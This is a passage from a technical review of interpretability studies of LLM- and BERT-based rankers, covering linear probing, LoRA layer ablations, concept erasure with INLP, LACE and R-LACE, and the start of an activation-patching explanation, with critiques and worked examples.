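Rankers built on large language models differ from BERT in more than size. RankLlama starts from Llama 2, in which attention runs only backwards, from each token to the ones before it. It reads the query, then the passage, then an end marker. A linear layer turns the marker's last vector into the score. Its developers adapted Llama 2 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix *W* frozen and adds a small trained update:

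$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

*B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. In the 7-billion-parameter RankLlama, *r* is 32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but *A* and *B* together have only 262,144.

Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025), in *Probing Ranking LLMs*, looked inside RankLlama for 19 features that engineers had designed for older ranking systems, such as the length of a passage. They took 500 queries from MS MARCO with 100 passages each, recorded the output of every layer and averaged it over the tokens. A linear probe then predicted each feature from the 4,096 averaged values, or from 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The probe was sparse, which means that its training minimised

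$$\text{squared error}+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|$$

with α set to 0.1. (This α has nothing to do with the one in LoRA.) The second term pushes most of the weights $w_j$ to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small number of values, which the researchers call neurons.

They counted a feature as strongly present if its R² was above 0.85 in any layer, and as absent if its R² was below 0.1 in the last layer. TF is a query term's frequency in the passage, and *L* is the passage's length.

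| Strongly present | Absent |
|---|---|
| Number of query terms that occur in the passage | Passage length |
| Share of query terms that occur in the passage | Sum, maximum and variance of TF |
| Mean of TF/*L* over the query terms | Sum and maximum of TF/*L* |
| Variance of TF × idf over the query terms | Sum and maximum of TF × idf |

They also list BM25 among the features they could not find. The results were similar for two more rankers, which they trained from Llama 3.1 and Pythia. In all four models, R² for the number and share of matched query terms was between 0.95 and 0.98, so the rankers encode very well how much of the query a passage covers. In RankLlama 7B, the strong features become easier to extract towards the last layer, whereas in the BERT rankers BM25 was easiest to extract near the middle.

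The column of absent features is less reliable. The two thresholds apply to different layers, so a feature that peaked in the middle layers and faded by the last, as BM25 did in BERT, could count as absent. Elsewhere, Chowdhury and colleagues describe these features as having no correlation in any layer, which would be a stronger claim. They also mistake a negative R² for a negative correlation between a feature and the neurons. A linear probe can fit a negative correlation with a negative weight, and R² falls below zero only when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

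The probe may have failed to find BM25 in RankLlama because the researchers calculated idf from each query's 100 retrieved passages instead of the whole collection. BM25 had retrieved those passages, so most contain the query's main words. If "yoga" occurs in 90 of the 100, its idf under the usual formula is log(10.5/90.5), or −2.15, and a passage that mentions yoga more often gets a lower score. Software often prevents negative values, but the word would still count for little. RankLlama also reads one passage at a time, so it has no access to the other 99. The failure on this version of BM25 therefore does not conflict with the success on BERT, where the labels were ordinary BM25 scores. It is still odd that the variance of TF × idf, which uses the same idf, was one of the strongest features.

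The probe's score for the sum of TF/*L* is also puzzling, because RankLlama's layers encode the number of matched query terms, the share of query terms that match, and the mean of TF/*L*. Dividing the number by the share gives the query's length (if three of five terms match, 3 / 0.6 = 5), and multiplying the length by the mean gives the sum. The layers must therefore contain the sum in some form. A linear probe can't divide or multiply, which explains a low score, but a score near zero is still surprising because the sum and the mean normally rise together.

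Chowdhury and colleagues also added three of the strong features together and found that probes could predict the sum, its square and its cube. They took this as a hint that the model has learned some power of the sum. But a probe that recovers only the sum can also predict its powers quite well, because a straight line fits them closely over a limited range of positive numbers. If *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear function of *x* explains 94 per cent of the variance of *x*² and 84 per cent of that of *x*³.

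To test whether the features also appear with unfamiliar text, the researchers repeated the probing with scientific papers and with questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. For most features, RankLlama 7B gave results similar to those for MS MARCO, as did the rankers built on Llama 3.1 and Pythia. In RankLlama 13B, a few features, including passage length and the sum of TF, were strong for MS MARCO but not for the other texts. The researchers suspect that the larger model overfitted to MS MARCO. It may have, but comparing how well the two sizes rank the scientific papers would test this more directly. If the larger model ranked them as well as the smaller one, the difference in the probes would hardly matter.

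The study has no results for untuned Llama, so we can't tell whether training for ranking produced the strong features. Training to predict the next word could also lead a model to encode whether a passage repeats words from an earlier line.

To check whether the rankers use what the probes found, the researchers estimated how much the neurons contribute to ranking quality. They used Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over all the combinations of other components it could join. The groups of neurons from successful probes ranked within the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases in RankLlama 7B and in 84 in the 13B version. This goes further than most probing studies, but the Shapley values are approximations. They also measure only how much the neurons contribute, and can't show that the feature is the reason, because a neuron that responds to matched query terms may also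 respond to other signs of relevance.

### Where training for ranking changes a language model

Researchers can also study individual layers using LoRA, which keeps its updates separate from the original weights. They can remove the updates from some layers and measure how well the model still ranks. This shows in which layers the training matters, but not what those layers encode.

Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, did this with rankers built from Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia, each with 32 layers. They trained updates only for the MLPs, the small networks that follow attention in each layer. The table gives nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 test.

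| Layers that keep their updates | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | .668 | .556 | .590 |
| 0 to 15 | .707 | .564 | .746 |
| 5 to 31 | .718 | .683 | .619 |

The Llama ranker scored .750 with all its updates and .186 with none. Layers 5 to 15 account for about 85 per cent of the gain. Nijasure and colleagues concluded that these layers contribute most, but Pythia improves a lot when layers 0 to 4 also keep their updates, and Mistral does when layers 16 to 31 also keep theirs.

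In another of their experiments, they trained updates for attention and MLPs together. Removing the attention updates then lowered the Llama ranker's score from .766 to .434, but a ranker trained with updates only for the MLPs reached .750. Updates learned together depend on each other, so a large loss after removal doesn't mean that the model could not have learned the task another way.

They also found that rank-1 updates worked about as well as larger ones for Llama and Pythia. Llama scored .751 at rank 1 and .762 at rank 8. A rank-1 update can change each weight matrix in only one direction. This suggests to me that most of what these rankers need was already in the language model, and that training mainly taught them to turn it into a score.

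Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (August 2026) examined the attention updates in RankLlama 7B in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*. In one experiment they kept only the updates in a six-layer window, and in another they removed only those updates. In both, layers 10 to 18 appeared to matter most. Keeping a window from this region recovered more than half of the ranker's gain in nDCG over the untuned model (.911 against .199). But some of this recovery probably comes from the MLPs, which kept their updates in every layer. In the 2025 study, the MLP updates alone had preserved about 43 per cent of the Llama ranker's gain. The test was also easy, with one relevant passage among 99 random ones.

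Perlman and colleagues then measured how training changed what the attention heads attend to. The share of attention going to rarer words rose in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the passage to the query rose in layers 8 to 22. Attention between identical words fell from layer 11 on, but that measure includes words within the same text and tokens that attend to themselves. The increase in a narrower measure, attention from passage words to the same words in the query, closely tracked the gain from keeping a window's updates (a rank correlation of 0.92).

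The correlation was equally high for attention to rarer words, but the researchers set the threshold for rarity at about the 180th most frequent word, so the measure mostly separates stop words from everything else. The correlations also come from 27 overlapping windows, and any two quantities that are high in the middle of the network and low at both ends will correlate strongly. The researchers describe their account as correlational.

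### Relevance itself, layer by layer

All the probes above test for components of relevance. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict human relevance grades directly. They used six general language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, none tuned for ranking. They gave each model a query, a passage and an instruction to judge relevance, then used the vector of the last token before the answer as input to linear probes. No query appeared in both the training and the test data.

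The probes did badly in the early layers and best in the middle-to-late ones. For most individual queries, the best layer was in the second half of the network. The researchers then compared the probes with the models' own answers on the TREC 2020 test, using Cohen's κ to measure how well each agreed with the human assessors. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In this version of the test, any grade above zero counts as relevant.

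| Model | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .354 | .381 |
| Qwen3-8B | .344 | .321 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .364 | .306 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .346 | .185 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | .379 | .241 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .331 | .193 |

In five of the six models, the probe agreed with the assessors more than the model's answer did. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that a model can encode a better estimate of relevance than it gives in its answer. With a stricter definition of relevance, however, the answers of all three Qwen models did better than their probes.

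Much of the difference may come from where the threshold for relevance is set. The assessors graded 32 per cent of the passages above zero, while Llama graded 76 per cent of those it assessed above zero. The probe had learned from human labels how often to classify a passage as relevant, but Llama had not. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to adjust Llama's own grades before measuring agreement.

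In *Where Relevance Emerges*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied the layers without training a probe. Their method gives a language model the query with 100 candidate passages and scores each passage by the attention it receives from the query's tokens. To remove the model's general biases, such as toward passages in certain positions, it subtracts the attention the passage receives when the query is "N/A". Earlier work had added up the scores from all layers, but Chen and colleagues ranked the passages by each layer's scores separately. Ranking quality followed a bell-shaped curve across the layers, peaking at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 18 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

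They chose four neighbouring layers for each model on the TREC tests and then used them on nine other collections. This is a proper test because the new data did not influence the choice of layers. Average nDCG@10 rose from .447 to .471 for Qwen3 8B, but only from .481 to .483 for Llama, and fell slightly for the smallest Qwen model (.418 to .416). In most of these models, the middle layers contain nearly all the information about relevance that attention provides, and the other layers add little or make the ranking worse.

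The attention scores peak near the middle, somewhat earlier than many of the linear probes do. This may be because attention shows where information moves from the passages to the query, while a probe on the last token shows where the result has arrived. That is only a guess, since the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

### Embedding models

An earlier layer of an embedding model is often better for comparing texts than the last, even though the model has no scoring layer that could take over the final step. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares every layer of three language models on MTEB, a large collection of tests for embeddings. In nearly every task, some earlier layer does better than the last, and the best one is often near the middle. The average improvement ranges from 2 to 16 per cent.

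*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that an earlier layer also outperforms the last in a version of LLM2Vec, which was trained to produce embeddings. Most of the other models were not, so a weak last layer is less surprising in them. The improvement for LLM2Vec is at least 2 per cent. Part of it comes from choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results, which would favour an earlier layer even if all the layers were equally good. The rankers of Fan and colleagues, which ranked best from their last layer, were trained and tested on the same task, whereas a general embedding model faces many tasks that its training did not cover.

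Carrying over layer numbers from BERT is also risky. In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026) followed the same texts through 25 embedding models and six untuned language models. They found the main directions in which the texts' vectors vary at each layer and measured how sharply these directions turn from one layer to the next. The sharpest turn came on average at 56 per cent of the depth in embedding models with two-way attention, like BERT, and at 89 per cent in those built from text generators. The texts' nearest neighbours changed at a similar rate throughout the BERT-like models, but changed less towards the end in the second group. These measurements don't identify any ability, but they make it doubtful that an ability found at layer 5 of 12 in BERT would be at the same relative depth in an embedding model built from Llama.

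## Removing an ability and measuring the loss in retrieval

A layer profile shows where a model encodes a property, but the model may never use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more direct test of use, which is to remove the property from the model's vectors, let the model finish its computation and measure how much worse it does at its main task. For example, if BERT relies on word classes to predict words, its predictions should get worse when word classes are removed from its vectors.

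In 2024, Wallat and colleagues applied this test to a dual encoder. To their knowledge, no one had used it on a search model before. The test works only if the researchers remove the property and nothing else, which is hard to do.

### Removing a direction

A linear probe with weights *w* computes *w*·*x* from a vector *x*. It therefore responds only to the part of *x* that lies along the direction *w*. If researchers subtract that part, the probe has nothing left to read:

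$$Px=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w,\qquad P=I-\frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}$$

Suppose the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the vector is (2, 1). Then *w*·*x* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2, and *w*·*w* is 1. The projection *P* subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gives 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero, as it will for any vector after this projection. Researchers call this a rank-one removal because it removes a single dimension, which would leave a BERT-base vector with the other 767.

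After one direction is removed, a new probe can often find the same property in another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They tried it on word vectors that lean towards male or female words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

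### What BERT needs to predict words

Elazar and colleagues used INLP on BERT's last layer. In the main version of the experiment, BERT's input includes the word it has to predict, so it predicts about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal. The table shows how well a probe predicts each property and how well BERT predicts words after the removal. The last column shows the results of a control in which they removed the same number of random directions.

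| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic link | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
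| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

The probes detect phrase boundaries easily (always guessing the more common label would score about 59), yet BERT predicts words slightly better after this information is removed. An earlier layer may have used phrase boundaries, but word prediction doesn't seem to depend on them in the last layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

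The result for syntactic links is much less clear. Removing them lowers word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 of the 768 directions at random lowers it by 82, so hardly any of the loss is specific to syntax. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for four of the properties and almost fully for the finer parts of speech, but only to 73.78 per cent for syntactic links. INLP had evidently removed other information along with the syntactic links.

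*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these tests with INLP and two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had recommended it over INLP because it leaves the rest of the space more stable. LEACE also removes few directions, and it is proven to leave no linear information about the property. In each cell below, the first number is word prediction after removing the property, and the second is word prediction after removing the same number of random directions.

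| Method | Syntactic links | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, the random removal did more damage than the real one in two of the three cases, but the real removal always did more with the other two methods. So BERT does use these properties, but the loss from removing syntactic links falls from 87 points in the original study to 15 or 7, which means most of the original loss was general damage.

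### LACE and R-LACE

Instead of INLP, Wallat and colleagues chose a method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which treats removal as a game between two players. One chooses the weights of a linear probe to minimize its error, and the other chooses a projection to maximize that error. The projection may remove only a fixed number of dimensions.

For a property that is a number, such as a BM25 score, the game has an exact solution. Let *X* contain one representation per row and *y* the scores, both with their averages subtracted. The solution is then

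$$P=I-\frac{X^\top y\,y^\top X}{y^\top XX^\top y}$$

This is the rank-one formula again, with $w=X^\top y$. Each entry of *w* measures how strongly one number in the representation varies with the property. After the projection, none of these numbers varies with the property, so a linear probe can do no better than guess the average. Wallat and colleagues call this version LACE.

A small invented example shows how it differs from INLP. Four texts have vectors of two numbers, and the property is 1 or −1.

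| Text | First number | Second number | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The best probe uses only the first number, so INLP removes it. The second number also tends to be higher when the property is 1, so INLP removes that in the next round and nothing is left. LACE calculates $X^\top y$ = (4, 2) and removes that direction. This leaves one of the two dimensions, the first number minus twice the second, which is −1, 1, 1 and −1 for the four texts and has no correlation with the property.

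No such formula exists for a property with classes, like question type. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes the set of all projections hard to search. R-LACE, the relaxed version, allows these averages during the search. It alternates between improving the probe and improving the removal, then turns the result into a true projection at the end.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. R-LACE needed to remove only one direction to cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.32 per cent to 52.48, about the level of always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.14 per cent to 78.86. INLP needed to remove about 100 directions, and profession accuracy fell to 71.94 per cent. Like INLP, R-LACE can leave information that non-linear classifiers can recover.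 After it removed gender from a set of word vectors, such classifiers still predicted gender correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Six properties in TCT-ColBERT

The model that Wallat and colleagues studied is TCT-ColBERT, a dual encoder with twelve layers, built on BERT. Despite its name, it compares one vector per text, not one per token as ColBERT does. They tested it for six properties, four of which resemble those in the 2023 study of BERT cross-encoders. The new ones are question type (whether a question asks for a person, a place, a number and so on) and term importance. For term importance they used the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight, a classical measure of how well a term separates relevant texts from the rest:

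$$\mathrm{RSJ}(t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid R)\;p(\neg t\mid\neg R)}{p(\neg t\mid R)\;p(t\mid\neg R)}$$

Here *p*(*t*|*R*) is the share of relevant texts that contain the term, and *p*(*t*|¬*R*) is the share of other texts that contain it. If "yoga" occurs in 80 per cent of the relevant passages and 1 per cent of the others, its weight is log 396, or 5.98. If "can" occurs in 60 per cent of the relevant passages and 50 per cent of the others, its weight is only 0.41.

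They trained a linear probe and a small network on each layer, five times each. For a property of the whole pair, the input was the average of the query's average vector and the passage's average vector. They then removed the property with LACE or R-LACE and trained the probes again. As a control, they removed random directions. (The pseudocode in the paper assigns LACE to classes and R-LACE to numbers, but the text and the results show that it was the other way round.)

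For the retrieval test, they applied the projection to the token vectors at one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and measured nDCG on TREC data. They changed only the query's vectors when removing question type, but changed both texts' vectors when removing the other properties.

| Property | Source of the labels | Easiest to extract at | Directions removed | Removal hurts retrieval at |
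|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term importance | RSJ weight | layers 7 to 9 | 1 | layers 9 and 10 |
| BM25 | the pair's BM25 score | layer 9 | 1 | layers 9 and 10 |
| Question type | 5,453 labelled questions | layer 10 | 4 | layers 10 and 11 |
| Named entities | name-tagging software | similar at all layers | 8 | almost every layer |
| Semantic similarity | a sentence-embedding model | layer 8 | 1 | no layer, noticeably |
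| Coreference | mentions within the passage | layers 4 and 5 | 1 | no layer, noticeably |

The probes could extract all six properties, but removal clearly hurt retrieval for only four. For those four, removal hurts at roughly the layers where the property is easiest to extract. The layer profiles of the other two, semantic similarity and coreference, suggest abilities that the removal test could not confirm. The paper shows the size of the losses only in a chart, so readers can use its text to separate the properties that matter from those that don't, but not to rank the four.

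The result for term importance is the most convincing because it fits two other findings. Formal and colleagues used a different method, deleting words, to show that ColBERT gives more influence to rarer words. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* found that a six-layer dual encoder used term frequency in layers 4 and 5, which are at about the same relative depth as layers 8 to 10 of a 12-layer model.

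Question type plausibly matters too. A question that starts with "where" needs a passage that names a place, so its vector should differ from that of a "who" question about the same topic. This might also partly explain why names matter in the passages.

### Why removal at the last layer does little

Removing from layer 12 any property except named entities had only a small effect. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model has by then transformed the information or combined it into something else, and they ask what the last layer contains instead.

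Part of the answer may lie in the arithmetic of the score. At the last layer, nothing remains to be computed except the inner product of the two vectors *u* and *v*. If *w* has length 1, removing it from both changes the score to

$$(Pu)\cdot(Pv)=u\cdot v-(w\cdot u)(w\cdot v)$$

The inner product is a sum of 768 terms, and with suitable axes the removal deletes only one of them. Unless that term is unusually large and differs a lot between passages, the ranking will hardly change, even if the model uses the property. Vectors altered at layer 9, by contrast, go through three more layers, where a small change can alter what the tokens attend to and so affect many of the final 768 numbers.

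The small effect at layer 12 is therefore weak evidence that the information has been transformed. The evidence would be stronger if Wallat and colleagues had reported how much the removed direction contributed to the score.

The layer at which removal does the most harm can also depend on the input. When the word was visible, Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than with random removal. When they hid the word, removal did the most harm at layer 3, the layers near it, and layer 12. Removal from a BERT-like model therefore doesn't always do the most harm near layer 10, and a peak there doesn't mean that the ability is always located at that depth.

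### The BM25 probe cannot compare the two texts

Averaging the query's vector and the passage's vector causes a more serious difficulty, which Wallat and colleagues do not discuss. Write $\bar u$ for the query's average vector at some layer and $\bar v$ for the passage's. A linear probe on their average computes

$$w\cdot\frac{\bar u+\bar v}{2}=\frac{w\cdot\bar u}{2}+\frac{w\cdot\bar v}{2}$$

One part depends only on the query and the other only on the passage. In TCT-ColBERT, neither vector contains information about the other text, so the probe cannot detect whether the query and passage match.

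In the invented collection from the first section, the one-word queries "yoga" and "chair" might have BM25 scores of 6.91 and 4.60 when each is paired with a passage about it, and zero when the two passages are swapped. The scores of the matching pairs then total 11.51, and those of the mismatched pairs total zero. But the probe's predictions must have the same total for the matching pairs as for the mismatched pairs, because both totals contain the same two query parts and the same two passage parts. The probe will put the passages in the same order for every query, whatever weights it learns.

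The probe can still predict BM25 scores fairly well, because queries with more words or rarer words have higher scores. This is the shortcut from the constructed example with two queries, and a linear probe has little else to use here. The small network could in principle detect a match, since the average of two similar vectors is longer than the average of two dissimilar ones. But its results followed the same trend as the linear probe's, which suggests that it mostly used the same shortcut.

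LACE builds its projection from these averages, so the "BM25" direction it removes probably reflects how rare or informative a text's words are. That would explain why BM25 and term importance are both easy to extract around layers 7 to 9 and matter at layers 9 and 10. They may be largely the same information. The loss in retrieval is therefore better evidence that the model uses the weight of words than that it uses lexical matching.

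The same problem affects semantic similarity. No direction in a query's vector can represent how similar the query is to a passage the model has not processed. Removing the direction LACE found therefore removes only whatever makes some texts score higher on similarity in general. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model "seems to rely on lexical over semantic matching", and call for more research on this surprising result. I don't think the experiment supports that conclusion, because the model's score is a comparison of two learned vectors, and the test leaves this comparison almost unchanged.

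A better test would avoid pooling the two texts. Researchers could look for directions in the passage vectors that predict which query words a passage contains, remove those directions, and see whether the model can still find passages that share words with the query. They could then do the same for related words that are not in the passage.

### Comparison with the cross-encoder

In the 2023 study, BM25, similarity and coreference were all easier to extract from the ranker than from untuned BERT. A year later, similarity and coreference appeared not to matter. Wallat and colleagues offer two explanations, one about method and one about architecture. They also compare the layers at which the probes did best:

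| Property | BERT cross-encoder, 2023 | TCT-ColBERT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 5 | 9 |
| Semantic similarity | 4 | 8 |
| Named entities | 4 | 4 |
| Coreference | 6 | 4 |

Their methodological explanation is that how easily a probe can extract information is only a proxy for the model's use of it. The verb tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues showed that this is right, and the explanation is enough to resolve the contradiction.

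Wallat and colleagues write that information peaks at an earlier layer in the cross-encoder than in the dual encoder. They suspect that architecture is the reason, because a dual encoder has to preserve what it needs for the match until the two texts meet after layer 12. In the table, the pattern holds for BM25 and similarity, the two properties that depend on both texts, but not for names or coreference, which the 2024 study labelled only within the passage. We would expect this if their explanation is right. However, the pooled probes can hardly measure the match, so the dual encoder's later peaks for BM25 and similarity may have a simpler cause, such as the layer at which a text's average vector best summarises its words.

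The two studies also used different labels. For similarity, the 2024 study replaced the fixed word vectors with a modern sentence-embedding model. For coreference, it used two mentions in the same passage, because a dual encoder cannot link a mention in the query to one in the passage. Yet those links could help a ranker most, because they connect the searcher's words to the passage. The 2024 study also did not test an untuned BERT, so we can't tell which of the six properties TCT-ColBERT gained from retrieval training.

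Their comparison also covers other studies, but its categories are rough. For example, it lists the pair tests of MacAvaney and colleagues under dual encoders, although those tests included several cross-encoders.

### When removal does no harm

If removing a property leaves retrieval unchanged, the model may not use that property, or the layers that use it may still be able to recover it. LACE brought the linear probes down to chance, but the small network's score for term importance fell only slightly. TCT-ColBERT's layers are also non-linear and might recover the information as the network did. Coreference is the most doubtful case because it had the largest gap between the linear probe and the network. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use coreference in a non-linear form.

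Later layers can also rebuild a property from the information that remains after its removal. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and probing the layers above. With the word visible, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 points less than usual when the removal was in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less when it was in the second half of the network. If TCT-ColBERT behaves similarly, a removal at layer 4 would do little harm even if the model needed the property, and the peak at layers 9 to 11 would partly reflect that too few layers remain to rebuild it.

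Wallat and colleagues removed each property from one layer at a time and do not report probing the layers above to see whether the model had rebuilt it. Removing a property from every layer at once would make it harder to rebuild, but the combined damage to the model would be greater and would need its own control.

Small effects are also hard to detect, because coreference probably matters for only a few of the judged TREC queries.

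### When removal does harm

A loss can also mislead, because a projection may damage information that the researchers did not intend to remove. Elazar and colleagues therefore tested how removing random directions affected the main task. Wallat and colleagues report a random-direction control only for the probes' accuracy. Their retrieval results compare the six removals with the unaltered model, but not with a random removal.

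This gap probably matters less than it seems. In the experiments of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, removing between 12 and 45 random directions from BERT's last layer lowered word prediction by at most 0.4 points. Removing one, four or eight random directions from TCT-ColBERT would most likely also have little effect, at least in the layers near the top. The removals for similarity and coreference serve as a rough control too. Each took away one direction, as did the removals for BM25 and term importance, but they hardly changed retrieval. The effect of removing BM25 and term importance is therefore unlikely to come from projection alone.

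R-LACE could not remove named entities completely without taking away a very large part of the space. Wallat and colleagues therefore removed eight directions, which took out much of the entity information but left the probe above chance. They state that this left other information in the vectors intact. However, their control measured how well a probe finds named entities after a random removal, not how well other probes work after named entities are removed. Eight directions that together distinguish people, places, dates and organisations could easily also contain a lot of information about a text's topic. This might be why removing them hurts retrieval at almost every layer, while the effects of the other removals are concentrated near the top. Probing for question type or term importance after removing named entities would show how much else was lost.

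Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise a more fundamental objection, which they apply to amnesic probing. They prove that when the property and the main task are correlated in a certain way in the training data, a probe can use the task's features even if the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then also removes part of what the model needs for the task, so the model's performance falls even if it never used the property. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the task's features as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

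The four texts from the LACE example show how this can happen in ranking. Suppose a ranker scores each text using only its second number, not the first, which encodes the property.

| Text | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | −0.4 |
| C | −1 | −0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.4 |

Before the removal, A ranks first, B and D tie for second, and C ranks last. Afterwards, A and D tie for first, and B and C tie for last. The ranking changes even though the ranker never uses the number that encodes the property, because LACE removes the part of the second number that is correlated with the property.

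A random-direction control would not detect this, because a random direction is unlikely to carry much task-relevant information. The second control of Elazar and colleagues would help more. If researchers gave the ranker the correct property labels and retrained its final step, a ranker that had lost only the property should recover. Wallat and colleagues do not report such a test. The test matters most for BM25 and term importance, which are bound to correlate with other signs of relevance.

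### Removing a property or changing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, doubt that removal is the right kind of intervention at all. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", hid the verb and had BERT choose between "lock" and "locks". The property to remove was whether the subject is singular or plural. They then measured completeness, which is high if a separately trained probe no longer favours any value of the property:

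$$\text{completeness}=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta$$

Here *k* is the number of possible values, and δ is the distance between the probe's predicted probabilities and an even split. They also measured selectivity, in this case how little the intervention changes what a probe says about another property. (This is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.) At BERT's last layer, the results were:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
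|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes the property | .33 | .78 |
| R-LACE | removes the property | .30 | .78 |
| AlterRep | changes the property to its other value | 1.00 | .72 |

A completeness of .30 with two values means that the probe still gives one of them a probability of about 0.85 on average. This low score may not mean that the removal failed, because completeness does not measure whether the probe is right. A probe that confidently predicts "plural" for half of the singular subjects and half of the plural ones would score badly, even though it could no longer get the subject's number from the vectors. Canby and colleagues trained these probes on unaltered vectors, and they suspect that the probes perform poorly on vectors unlike those they were trained on.

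This suspicion, the more important part of the criticism, also applies to the ranker. Every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so a vector without that information corresponds to no possible input. Similarly, every query–passage pair has a BM25 score, and removing all information about BM25 from a vector does not turn it into the vector of a pair that scores zero. The layers above may react as much to the unusual vector as to the missing information, just as rankers react to shuffled text.

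Newer methods address different parts of the problem. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) combines linear removal with a method that also targets non-linear information. Removing more dimensions still erases more of the property but preserves less of everything else, and no single setting is best for all cases. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a method that can represent several properties and the main task together, which might help when they are correlated. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests interventions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the much smaller Pythia-70M. It compares its new method with AlterRep and two others that change a property's value instead of removing it.

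These methods come from work on general language models, and the evidence for the six properties in retrieval comes only from TCT-ColBERT. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* covers term frequency, so it does not show whether other dual encoders need information about names or question types.

Changing a property would be a stricter test of a retriever than removing it, because the expected result is a specific change in the ranking and not just a loss. For example, researchers could alter the vector for "where did the composer die" to resemble that of a "when" question. If the model uses question type, passages that give the date should move up and passages that give only the place should move down. General damage to the vector would also lower nDCG, but would be unlikely to reorder the passages in this way.

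## Tracing the components that compute relevance

Removing a property from one layer can show that later layers depend on it, but not which parts of the network computed it or how it reached the score. Researchers look for those parts with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. The copied values come from a real text, which avoids having to construct a vector that lacks a property every text has, but combining two runs may still produce a state unlike any the ranker normally computes.

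### How activation patching works

The method relies on the way a layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h^{(\ell)}=h^{(\ell-1)}+\sum_j a^{(\ell,j)}+m^{(\ell)}$$

where $a^{(\ell,j)}$ is the output of attention head *j* and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP. Each head contributes its own term, so researchers can replace one head's output without touching the other heads in that layer.

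Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted the method to rankers in 2024. One of their examples pairs the query "average snowfall nyc" with a sentence about snowfall in New York. The procedure takes three runs:

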